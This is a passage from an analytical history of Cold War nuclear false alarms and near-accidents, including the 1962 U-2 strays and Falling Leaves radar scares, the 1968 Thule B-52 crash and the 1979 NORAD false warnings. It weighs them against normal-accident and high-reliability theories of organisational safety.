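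If this happened, it is more alarming than anything at Duluth, Malmstrom or Vandenberg, because the error would have been a launch order from inside the American chain of command, repeated after a challenge. An optimist could still point out that Bassett caught the error by comparing the order with the state of alert, a check any officer could learn. But Bassett died before the story came out, other veterans of the Okinawa missile force have publicly denied it, and no published record of the message confirms it. Neither side should rely much on the Okinawa account until there is better evidence, such as a log from the operations centre.

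## Cuban missile crisis: the U-2 over Siberia and the false radar warnings

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. To monitor Soviet tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, Strategic Air Command sent U-2s from Alaska to the North Pole to collect samples of radioactive air. The flights were unrelated to Cuba and continued throughout October. The National Security Archive (2008) published documents about them that the journalist Michael Dobbs had found for his book *One Minute to Midnight*. According to the Archive, nobody at the White House or at the top of the Pentagon was paying attention to the flights.

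Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* describes two navigation errors on northern flights that August. Phillips, a doctor who campaigned for nuclear abolition, follows Sagan's book wherever accounts differ. A U-2 from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons flew 20 degrees off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. Commanders decided to move the bomber route, but the order had not gone out by October, so B-52s flew the old route throughout the crisis. U-2 pilots had orders during the crisis to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace, but those orders could not help a pilot who did not know his position.

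### The flight of 27 October

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, at 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October on an eight-hour round trip. A rescue aircraft went with him as far as Barter Island, off the north coast of Alaska. After that he had to navigate by the stars with a sextant, but about halfway to the Pole the northern lights dazzled him. At about noon, when he should have been landing at Eielson, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula, the part of Siberia nearest Alaska.

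Soviet MiG fighters took off from Pevek, on the north coast of the peninsula, at 11:56, and more took off from Anadyr, on the south coast, at 12:29. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, they had orders to shoot the intruder down. They followed Maultsby but could not reach him, presumably because he was flying at about 70,000 feet.

Former Strategic Air Command staff told Dobbs that the Americans could follow both Maultsby and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air defence communications. This ability was a closely guarded secret, so they could not tell Maultsby what they knew. The people guiding him home had to rely on simpler clues. According to The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole*, the rescue crew saw the sun starting to rise but Maultsby said he could not, which meant he was far west of his route.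 Navigators then told him to turn left until Orion's Belt was off his right wingtip. Orion was to the south, so he would be heading east, towards Alaska.

Maultsby had fuel for nine hours and forty minutes, according to HistoryNet, and he shut down his engine at 1:28 p.m. to glide the rest of the way. Two F-102 interceptors from Galena, in western Alaska, had orders to guide him in and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. Their squadron had replaced its conventional weapons with nuclear-tipped Falcon air-to-air missiles when it went to DEFCON 3 earlier that week, so the interceptors were carrying nuclear weapons, which, Phillips writes, either pilot could have used at his own discretion. Maultsby landed at Kotzebue, on the Alaskan coast, at 2:25 p.m.

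The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned at 1:41 p.m. that the aircraft was missing and telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then an hour and three-quarters had passed since the first MiGs took off, and Maultsby was already gliding. Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, was busy with the loss of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba and learned about the polar mission only when Strategic Air Command headquarters telephoned to ask what his plane was doing over Russia. McNamara recalled a second U-2 that had followed Maultsby north to collect more air samples, cancelled all such missions and ordered an investigation.

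The times come from Pentagon and White House records, and the route comes from a National Archives map that also shows the MiGs' tracks. Other details come from interviews and Maultsby's unpublished journals because the government's investigation was still secret in 2008, according to Dobbs's article in Vanity Fair. General David Burchinal's 1975 account is embroidered. He recalled McNamara running from a meeting and shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline was installed only after the crisis. Accounts also disagree about where the fuel ran out. Phillips says it ran out over Siberia, while the National Security Archive says it ran out as Maultsby left Soviet airspace. The location matters because a gliding U-2 loses height and eventually comes within reach of fighters.

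The danger most often discussed is that Soviet commanders might have mistaken the plane for the start of an attack. Khrushchev raised it the next day in his message to Kennedy, writing that the intruder could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". His letter is good evidence of the complaint he wanted to make, but not of what the officers tracking the plane believed. A single aircraft wandering over a remote peninsula would have been an unlikely way to begin a nuclear war. The other danger was a fight between the F-102s and the MiGs, but the MiGs would have had to follow Maultsby to the edge of Alaska to meet the F-102s, and none of these accounts reports a meeting.

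Perrow's theory describes the origin of the incident well. One part of the Air Force was collecting air samples and another was arming interceptors, and neither had a reason to think about the other until the northern lights disrupted the U-2's navigation. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* quotes Kennedy's reaction that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". The remark was slightly unfair to Maultsby, since nobody had sent word that the flights should stop.

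High-reliability theorists can point to the rescue crew and the navigators, who worked out a safe way home with very little information while their superiors in Washington knew nothing. The F-102 pilots also had great freedom to act. They fired nothing, but that doesn't show whether they used this freedom well or never had occasion to use it. Learning from the incident was mixed. McNamara stopped the flights at once, but the official history of Maultsby's unit describes his mission as "100 per cent successful".

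### Falling Leaves

When the missiles appeared in Cuba, the United States had no radar that could detect a launch from there. Its missile warning radars faced north because planners had assumed that Soviet missiles would come over the Arctic. Strategic Air Command urgently wanted the gap closed, since its bombers needed warning to take off before missiles destroyed them. The Air Force responded with an emergency network, code-named Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reprints long passages from Sagan's account of the network.

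The network used three existing radars. The best, at Moorestown, New Jersey, was the prototype of a radar then under construction for BMEWS, according to Wikipedia's *Falling Leaves (radar network)*. The other two, at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were meant as independent backups. Laredo's space-tracking radar received display equipment from a station in Alaska. At Thomasville, the Sperry Corporation modified an aircraft-detection radar with parts that had been tested in Pennsylvania and Virginia.

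| Station | Usual work of the radar | Watching Cuba from |
|---|---|---|
| Moorestown, New Jersey | Missile warning prototype, tracking objects in space | 24 October |
| Laredo, Texas | Tracking objects in space | 28 October |
| Thomasville, Alabama | Tracking aircraft | 30 October |

The backups had many faults. Laredo ran short of spare parts, nobody had sent the maintenance instructions for its display, the contractor's crews were undertrained, and there was no quick and accurate way to test the system. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency. It had a telephone hotline to NORAD, but in the first days a classified written message between the station and Air Defense Command took more than two hours to arrive. Veterans who commented on Kelly's post remember Thomasville more favourably. One radar repairman wrote that the set ran at its best in this period,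 once the spare parts had come.

The operators expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact in the southern United States, far less than for a missile from the Soviet Union.

### The Titan launch

When the crisis began, the Pentagon postponed every rocket launch that would cross Cuba, including a Thor launch due on 24 October, in case Soviet or Cuban forces mistook one for an attack. A few of the many missiles and satellites launched from Cape Canaveral, in Florida, flew over the island. In November 1960 pieces of a Thor rocket had fallen there and reportedly killed a cow, and the Castro government had protested.

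Apparently nobody considered that the new American radars might make the same mistake. Other launches from Florida continued on schedule, and no one had arranged to notify the Falling Leaves stations in advance. On the afternoon of 26 October the Air Force fired a Titan II on a test flight towards the south Atlantic. Neither of the backup radars was working yet when the operators at Moorestown saw a missile on their screens. They followed it for a few tense minutes before it proved to be heading south-east, with no predicted impact in the United States.

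This is some of the better evidence for high-reliability theory in Sagan's book, and he credits the system for it. A single radar with no backup had distinguished a harmless missile from a hostile one. The organisation also learned quickly. Colonel William Watts flew to the missile test centre to explain the problem, and by the next day the centre had changed its rules on announcing launches. Sagan found no further alarms from American missile tests.

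However, the correction covered only missile tests, which had caused this alarm. The operators also needed to know about anything else that might cross the beam, such as satellites.

### A missile heading for Tampa

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, the Moorestown crew was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Phillips writes that the operators became confused and reported over the voice line to NORAD headquarters that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. He adds that they told the national command post that a nuclear attack was under way, and that all of NORAD went on alert.

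Two checks that might have stopped the report were missing. The overlapping radars should have been able to confirm or contradict Moorestown, but neither was working that morning. They would have detected the satellite too, but not the missile on Moorestown's tape. The crew should also have received routine notice of passing satellites, but the facility that supplied it had been given other work for the duration of the crisis.

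NORAD received word that nothing had detonated at 9:02, the predicted time, and Moorestown explained what had gone wrong. If the warning was as short as the operators expected, the alarm can't have lasted more than about five minutes before 9:02.

Some retellings place this event at Thomasville, Alabama. Phillips and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* place it at Moorestown, and the Air Force's history practically rules out Alabama. McMullen and colleagues record that work on the Thomasville radar began on 27 October and finished on the 29th, and that the task force assigned to watch for missiles took control of it before dawn on the 30th. Thomasville therefore had no working missile warning radar when the Tampa report went out. The confusion may have begun with a smaller scare. A commenter on Kelly's post who said he had been an operator at Thomasville that autumn remembered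 one apparent launch there, which the crew quickly recognised as false.

A second false warning reached NORAD at 5:26 the same afternoon, just after Laredo had started work. Its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia and reported them by telephone. Officers at headquarters could not tell that the call came from Laredo. They thought it came from Moorestown, the more reliable station, and so gave it more weight than it deserved. Moorestown did not contradict it. By the time the warning reached NORAD's commander-in-chief, nobody had reported an impact, and he or his staff gave it "low credence".

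The afternoon's mistake illustrates Perrow's objection to redundancy well. The problem that morning was that Moorestown had no backup. It had one by the afternoon, but the backup produced a false warning of its own. Headquarters confused the two stations and so found the warning more convincing.

A fourth scare is much less certain. Bernard Lovell, the director of the Jodrell Bank observatory in England, wrote in 1968 that the explosion of a Soviet spacecraft in orbit during the crisis led the Americans to believe a massive missile attack was starting. Phillips dates the explosion to 24 October. American tracking stations received notice of the debris a week later, but NORAD's command post logs for those days were still classified when Phillips wrote, so there is little evidence for Lovell's claim about the American reaction.

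### Who held back?

On an optimistic reading, the people involved on 28 October received a frightening report, passed it on as they should, and did nothing irreversible. One missile from Cuba could not have destroyed the American nuclear forces, so there was no military need to respond before it landed. There were also many steps between a telephone call from New Jersey and a decision to fire. Someone would have had to brief Kennedy, and he would have had to act on a report from one radar that had been monitoring Cuba for four days.

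This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence that anyone chose to hold back. If the report reached headquarters three or four minutes before the predicted impact, the officers there may simply have run out of time, and the record would look the same in either case. A log showing that an officer received a recommendation to launch bombers and refused it would strengthen the case for restraint. Operators solved the problem on 26 October by following the missile's track, whereas both warnings on 28 October were settled when no explosion occurred.

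The absence of an explosion is a reliable sign that a warning was false, but it comes too late for a network meant to get bombers off the ground before missiles landed. If Strategic Air Command had acted on the warning as the planners intended, bombers would have been taking off at 9:01 on a report that turned out to be false at 9:02. Bombers can turn back, so this would not have been war. But Kennedy had announced on 22 October that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack calling for full retaliation. We can only guess how officers would have behaved if something else had gone wrong at 9:02, such as a large industrial explosion near Tampa.

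On the pessimistic reading, the Tampa warning was a normal accident that stopped early. A test tape and a satellite are each harmless, and a station can manage for a while without its backups or satellite notices, but together these conditions produced a report of nuclear attack. The afternoon warning also comes close to the hidden common-mode failures described in *Limits of safety*, because a satellite had now misled the crews of two stations in one day.

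It is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the morning's combination of a simulated attack and a passing satellite. Anyone running a simulation on equipment that was guarding against a real attack had reason to worry that people would confuse the two, and the space trackers at Moorestown were well aware that satellites pass overhead. Perrow's definition requires only that nobody did foresee the interaction, which is probably true here. But if an hour's thought would have revealed it, high-reliability theorists can blame inadequate preparation and argue that a crew with more time would have prepared better.

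### Haste

Much of what went wrong in Falling Leaves happened because it was built in days. With a few more weeks, the Air Force could have started all three radars together, supplied the missing parts and instructions, trained the crews at Laredo, arranged for launch notices, and made sure headquarters knew which station was calling. The satellite notices were also lost because of the emergency, since somebody had decided that the facility had more urgent things to do.

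Other features would have remained however long the Air Force had taken to build the network. Radar operators see an object's track on a screen and have to infer what it is, and things other than missiles will cross the beam. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts that in 1960 the BMEWS radar in Greenland, part of a planned and permanent system, picked up echoes from the moon that generated a report of a missile attack. Crews must also test their equipment, and unless someone pays for a second set, they must run the tests on the one they are using to watch for missiles. Simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live displays again in 1979, when nobody was in a hurry. A missile from Cuba would also still have arrived within minutes.

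Haste is also a poor excuse for errors in a warning system, because governments hurry most in a crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous. In October 1962 the Air Force had to choose between a bad radar network and none, and it may well have been right to choose the bad one, given how exposed the bombers were. But if defenders of high-reliability theory blame the errors on haste, they should expect similar errors in the next crisis unless someone has prepared for it.

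Preparing for false warnings depended on what the Air Force recorded. The official after-action reports mentioned no serious false warnings from Falling Leaves, and Sagan writes that they at first seemed to confirm the optimists' view. He later found the three incidents in log books, unit histories and interviews with people who had been there. NORAD's history for the second half of 1962 gave only six of its 88 pages to the largest operation the command had ever undertaken, according to the American Historical Association. The after-action report on Falling Leaves recommended setting up the same emergency network again in another superpower crisis.

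## The 1968 Thule bomber crash and the limits of redundancy

The Falling Leaves radars lacked working backups because the Air Force had built the network in days. The Air Force had years to plan for losing the BMEWS radar at Thule, and by 1968 it had three ways to check whether the station was still there. A Soviet attack over the Arctic might well have begun with a strike on Thule, so if the station went silent, officers in the United States had to know whether a bomb had destroyed it or a communications line had broken.

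### The aircraft over the radar

Strategic Air Command faced that question on the night of 24 November 1961, when every line between its headquarters and NORAD went dead and it lost contact with the missile warning radars. Phillips, whose account the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation publishes, writes that the lines were supposed to follow independent routes. General Power therefore had to decide whether the cause was an enemy attack or the failure of every line at once. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines and waited for orders. Then a B-52 flying near Thule radioed the station and reported that there had been no attack. The lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

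The aircraft could settle the matter because its radio did not depend on anything in Colorado. During the 1960s the command kept a B-52 circling over Thule on a mission code-named Hard Head. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the crew had to keep the base and its radar in sight at all times. The mission was part of the airborne alert, so the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, generally four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones.

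The third safeguard, besides the aircraft and the station's ordinary link, was the bomb alarm system. The Air Force put sensors near important sites to report the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast destroyed the sensors. Each sensor had a light at the command posts that was green if the sensor was working, yellow if it was broken or out of contact, and red if it had detected a flash. The alarm was not fully reliable. When a power cut blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, all the lights for the region should have turned yellow, but Phillips reports that circuit errors turned two of them red, for different cities. The government's emergency planning office went on full alert, though apparently the military did not.

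Officers could compare the three safeguards roughly as follows:

| Ordinary link to Thule | Bomb alarm | B-52 overhead | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yellow | Reports the base intact | Broken line |
| Working | Red | Reports the base intact | Faulty alarm |
| Silent | Yellow | Silent | Unclear |
| Silent | Red | Silent | Nuclear attack |

### 21 January 1968

*Project Crested Ice* (1970), a special issue of the Air Force safety magazine *USAF Nuclear Safety*, gives the Air Force's account of the crash. The bomber, call sign HOBO 28, took off with a spare pilot so that the regular crew could rest. About five hours into the flight, the spare pilot took over the copilot's seat. The cabin was cold, so he followed the approved procedure and switched to an emergency source of very hot air. He turned it down when the others complained of the heat. Then someone smelled burning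 rubber. The navigator searched the lower compartment and found nothing. On a second search he moved a metal box and found a fire, which he could not put out with either of the two extinguishers on board.

The pilot reported the fire to a ground station and asked to land at Thule. Soon after he began to descend, the aircraft lost all electrical power and he ordered everyone out. Six of the seven men ejected and survived. The regular copilot, who had been resting, had no ejection seat and died of a head injury, probably as he left through a hatch in the burning lower deck. The empty bomber flew over the base and hit the sea ice seven miles to the west at 3:39 p.m., according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026). The conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated and scattered radioactive material over the ice, but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

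By Perrow's definitions, the crash was closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident. A fire cut the power, which left the crew unable to land. Sagan was interested in a system accident that did not happen, in which the crash would have interacted with the warning system.

### Sagan's counterfactual

Phillips summarises what Sagan thought could have happened. It takes five steps:

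1. The bomber crashes on the base, or close to it, instead of seven miles away.
2. The conventional explosives in at least one bomb set off a nuclear explosion.
3. The explosion cuts the station's link and turns the bomb alarm red. The B-52 that should have reported what happened no longer exists.
4. Officers in the United States are left with the last row of the table, and hardly any of them would expect an accident to produce it.
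5. Officials in Washington look at the map of bomber routes that the president has approved and find no flight near Thule, because someone had apparently changed the route without informing the White House.

The first step is easy to imagine. Both the pilot and the spare pilot parachuted onto the base, and even at 300 miles an hour an aircraft covers seven miles in less than a minute and a half. It was no coincidence that the bomber was so close, since a crew in trouble over northern Greenland would naturally head for the runway at Thule. The Nuclear Information Project notes that nuclear-armed B-52s made several emergency landings there in the 1960s. Almost any serious fault on the monitoring aircraft would therefore lead its crew to fly their bombs towards the radar they were watching. The aircraft and the station were not independent, even though they shared no wires or components.

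The last step is weaker because, although Washington may have had the wrong map, Strategic Air Command had sent the bomber to Thule and knew it was there. HOBO 28's pilot had also reported the fire to a ground station, where someone could have explained the silence if the station was outside Greenland. If it was at Thule, the explanation might have been lost with the base. Phillips writes that the crew had no time to contact Strategic Air Command's headquarters.

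Officers would also have had reasons to doubt an attack. Thule's radar should have detected Soviet missiles some minutes before any of them landed, and the other BMEWS stations would have continued to report no missiles. A saboteur or a low-flying aircraft could have caused an explosion without warning, but the longer nothing followed it, the less it would have looked like an attack. In 1961, when the command lost contact with all the radars and could not explain why, it started its bombers' engines and looked for more information. That is the best guide to what it would have done after an explosion at Thule. A B-52 near Thule supplied the information in 1961, but no such aircraft would have been left in Sagan's scenario.

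### Could the bombs have exploded?

A crash on the base without a nuclear explosion could still have silenced the radar, its communications and the aircraft together. But the bomb alarm should then have turned yellow, leaving officers uncertain but with no positive sign of an attack. In a story posted in 2002 on a website about Cold War communications, Wentworth claims that a late friend who had worked at Thule told him that the bomber hit the alarm's cable and that Strategic Air Command believed for some time that a nuclear bomb had destroyed the base. The alarm was designed to turn yellow if its cable was cut, although the 1965 power failure shows that the circuits did not always work as designed. The story is second-hand and adds a secret passenger who does not appear in the official account of the crew, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

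The full counterfactual depends on whether the B28 was "one-point safe", meaning that it would give no nuclear yield if an accident detonated its conventional explosives at a single point. These explosives surround the bomb's nuclear material and must go off in a precise pattern to start a nuclear explosion. Phillips writes that nobody could guarantee one-point safety for the bombs of the time, but USAF Nuclear Safety held that their design "precluded any nuclear reaction".

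The crash tested the bombs' safety, and none of the four produced a nuclear yield. If each bomb had had an independent chance of doing so, this result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a chance as high as 53 per cent. Nobody supposes the risk was nearly that large, but the evidence that it was small has to come from elsewhere. In its *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, the Department of Defense lists 32 accidents and reports that none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is more reassuring, though in many of the early accidents the bomb did not have its nuclear capsule inserted and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

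Later work by the government's own weapons engineers makes the Air Force's certainty hard to defend. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes an internal history by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the bombs' safety equipment. A mid-1970s review concluded that, for some kinds of accident, nobody could predict how likely any weapon in the stockpile was to produce a nuclear detonation. Sandia's engineers then named four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the B28. Their findings show that "precluded" was too strong a word, but not that a B28 would have exploded on hitting the base at Thule, since their concern covered the electrical arming system as well as the explosives. A nuclear explosion remains the least likely of Sagan's five steps, and there is no good way to estimate its probability.

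### The arithmetic of backups

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to work before it could go off. Such arguments depend on the mechanisms being independent of one another. In the Goldsboro crash of 1961, the impact alone turned the safety switch on one bomb to "armed".

If two independent channels each fail once in every 100 demands, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or once in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's failures are instead common-cause failures that disable both, the shared causes alone produce a joint failure in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The other nine-tenths are independent and coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925.

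More than nine in ten of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so adding channels hardly helps. If the same tenth of failures disables all three channels in a three-channel system, the rate of joint failure is about one in 1,000, barely lower than with two. It would be one in a million if the three channels were independent.

The assumption of independence also affects what officers infer when everything fails. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a Soviet attack on a given day at 1 in 100,000 and believes that each of three channels has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing that day. All three would fail by coincidence only one day in a million, so if they go silent, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of an attack. If he allows for a shared cause, and an accident would silence all three about one day in 1,000, the odds become 100 to 1 against an attack. The numbers are invented,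 but the general point holds for Thule. The more an officer trusts his safeguards to be independent, the more alarmed he will be when one accident disables them all.

Backup sensors can also increase false warnings. If either of two sensors can raise an alarm, and each gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. Requiring both to agree reduces it to 1 in 10,000 if the errors are independent. But the system then misses a real attack whenever either sensor does, or about 2 per cent of the time if each sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks. A common compromise is to install three sensors and sound the alarm when any two agree. On the same assumptions, false alarms and missed attacks each fall to about 1 in 3,400.

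High-reliability theorists can accept all of this and still recommend redundancy. Two channels that fail together once in 925 demands are about nine times better than one that fails once in 100. They would add that a good organisation looks for different kinds of backup, so that few causes can disable them all, as the Navy did with the many communication devices on its carriers. The B-52 that ended the alarm in 1961 was a backup of this kind. On the day of the crash, too, a message soon reached the Air Force's command post in Washington, and officers there were dealing with an accident within the hour.

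HOBO 28 was about as different from a telephone cable as a backup can be, but it still threatened the station because it flew overhead with bombs on board. Comparing only the equipment would not have revealed this danger. Leveson and her colleagues, who criticize both schools, would look for ways to remove such a hazard before adding backups.

### Sagan on guards

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, and gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, because every new guard might be a traitor who can defeat the others from inside. The second is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect a colleague to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people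 take more risks because they feel better protected.

Sagan later found a clear case of shirking in the Air Force. In August 2007, crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them from Minot to Barksdale. In *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, he explains that nobody verified the missile type because each person relied on a colleague to do it.

The best reply to the paper appeared in the same issue of the journal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's work and that it is wrong to treat them as independent parts. He even added to Sagan's list, pointing out that a site which hires in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully and overwork the guards it has. But he showed that Sagan's most striking result depended on one assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent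 effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by a fixed proportion instead. The figures below follow from his description if a defence succeeds whenever at least one guard does:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each keeps 85% per addition | Each keeps 95% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
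| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. If each guard keeps 85 per cent of his effectiveness, protection levels off at four or five guards and then slowly declines. At 95 per cent, protection keeps improving until it is nearly complete. Bunn thought proportional models more plausible because people experienced in guarding dangerous sites employ far more than six guards, but he had no data to establish how protection changes as guards are added. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

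Bunn also pointed to ways that adding guards can improve security. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outnumbered may run away, and more colleagues would give them a reason to stay. A larger force can post people in pairs, so that no traitor is ever alone with something vital. A single traitor, who would be a disaster in a force of five, may matter little in a force of twenty.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as guards were added and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not have the effect Sagan expected. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the strength of each effect at a real site remains unknown. Only common-mode error clearly applies to Thule, since neither shirking nor overcompensation played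 any obvious part in the crash.

### The end of the airborne alert

Strategic Air Command took the bombs off its airborne-alert aircraft almost at once. The Nuclear Information Project writes that the command gave the order the day after the crash, while *The Broken Arrow Project* attributes it to McNamara a few days later. The command then wound down the airborne alert. Bombers still stood armed beside their runways until 1991, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, but they no longer patrolled with hydrogen bombs. To high-reliability theorists, this is how learning from an accident should work, with a quick decision and a permanent repair.

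The Pentagon also stopped the practice late, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) and two years after another B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and scattered plutonium there. The danger Sagan described was known by 1959, when a Sandia study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". This is awkward for Perrow's theory of unforeseen interactions, because someone had foreseen the general danger, though perhaps not that the aircraft guarding the radar could be its source.

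It is hard to tell how much of the change came from learning. The Department of Defense later gave three reasons for ending the airborne alert: the accidents, especially Palomares and Thule; the rising cost; and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive a surprise attack and respond quickly. The last two would have counted against the flights even if no bomber had crashed. The department did not cite the possibility of a false warning.

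Politics probably hurried the decision. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory and was holding an election less than 48 hours after the crash. The American embassy told Washington to stress that the bomber had been diverted to Thule. The Nuclear Information Project calls this official story a lie, since the aircraft had been there to watch the base. Outside scrutiny is one of Rochlin's criteria, and the bomber patrols had mostly escaped it until the crash scattered plutonium on the ice in Greenland.

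The simplicity of the fix is the strongest evidence that it came late. In December 1969 Strategic Air Command briefed the Danish liaison officer at Thule on that year's monitoring mission, which flew without nuclear weapons and stayed out of Greenland's airspace. Crews could evidently watch the radar without carrying bombs, and the command could have made this change years earlier with little effect on the mission.

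The Air Force's public account of the accident barely covered such lessons. USAF Nuclear Safety devoted its special issue mainly to the clean-up, and its introduction describes a disaster turned into "a classic example of international cooperation". The clean-up deserved some of that praise, and a public magazine could hardly discuss weaknesses in the warning system. But Air Force readers who learned about Thule from the issue would have remembered a successful recovery operation.

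## The 1979–1980 NORAD false warnings and learning from error

NORAD's record from October 1979 to June 1980 is a better test of whether an organisation learns than a single accident such as the Thule crash. The same combination of events rarely recurs, so after a single accident it is hard to tell whether the repair worked. In those eight months NORAD's officers dealt with several false warnings, including one in which a simulated attack appeared on live displays, much as a test tape had confused the radar crew at Moorestown in 1962. Officials wrote memos about the warnings within days, and Congress and its auditors investigated, so it is possible to trace what NORAD changed after one failure and whether the change helped with the next.

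### The conferences

Four command posts watched for a missile attack: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the posts shared information. Satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analyzed the data and sent the results to the other posts. To confirm that the lines were working, NORAD also continuously sent the other posts filler messages, which had the same layout as a real attack report but with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles.

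When the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether North America was in danger. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater's figures cover eighteen months:

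| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, nearly seven a day, mostly concerned changes to the sensors or heat sources that resembled rockets in satellite data. About eight a month dealt with something that might have threatened North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes the false warning of 6 June 1980. But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

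Officers who sort out false indications every day get the constant practice that the Berkeley researchers admired on aircraft carriers, but they may also get used to such indications. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote in November 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year. They could only estimate because nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980, which also made it hard to learn from them.

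### Mount Hebo

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had indicated that a submarine had fired a missile, which would come down 150 nautical miles off the coast. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. He did not mention any forces going on alert.

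Procedure required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start a higher-level call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but decided against it because neither of the two other radars covering the west coast confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. High-reliability theorists would approve of his judgement, even though he departed from procedure. Odom drew the less comfortable lesson that he could have put the president on the line instantly but given him only uncertain data.

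Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that nobody had found a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit was a possible cause, but further investigation had made this seem less likely, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. He thought they might never learn the cause. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless listed it, without qualification, as a rocket body in a decaying orbit. Later work may have settled the question, or the guess may have been repeated until people treated it as a finding.

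A similar warning had occurred earlier, in June 1978, when a computer mistake at another radar, PARCS, led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, according to Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978). PARCS had also reported a falling space object with "high confidence" a few weeks before the Mount Hebo warning.

### The simulated attack of 9 November

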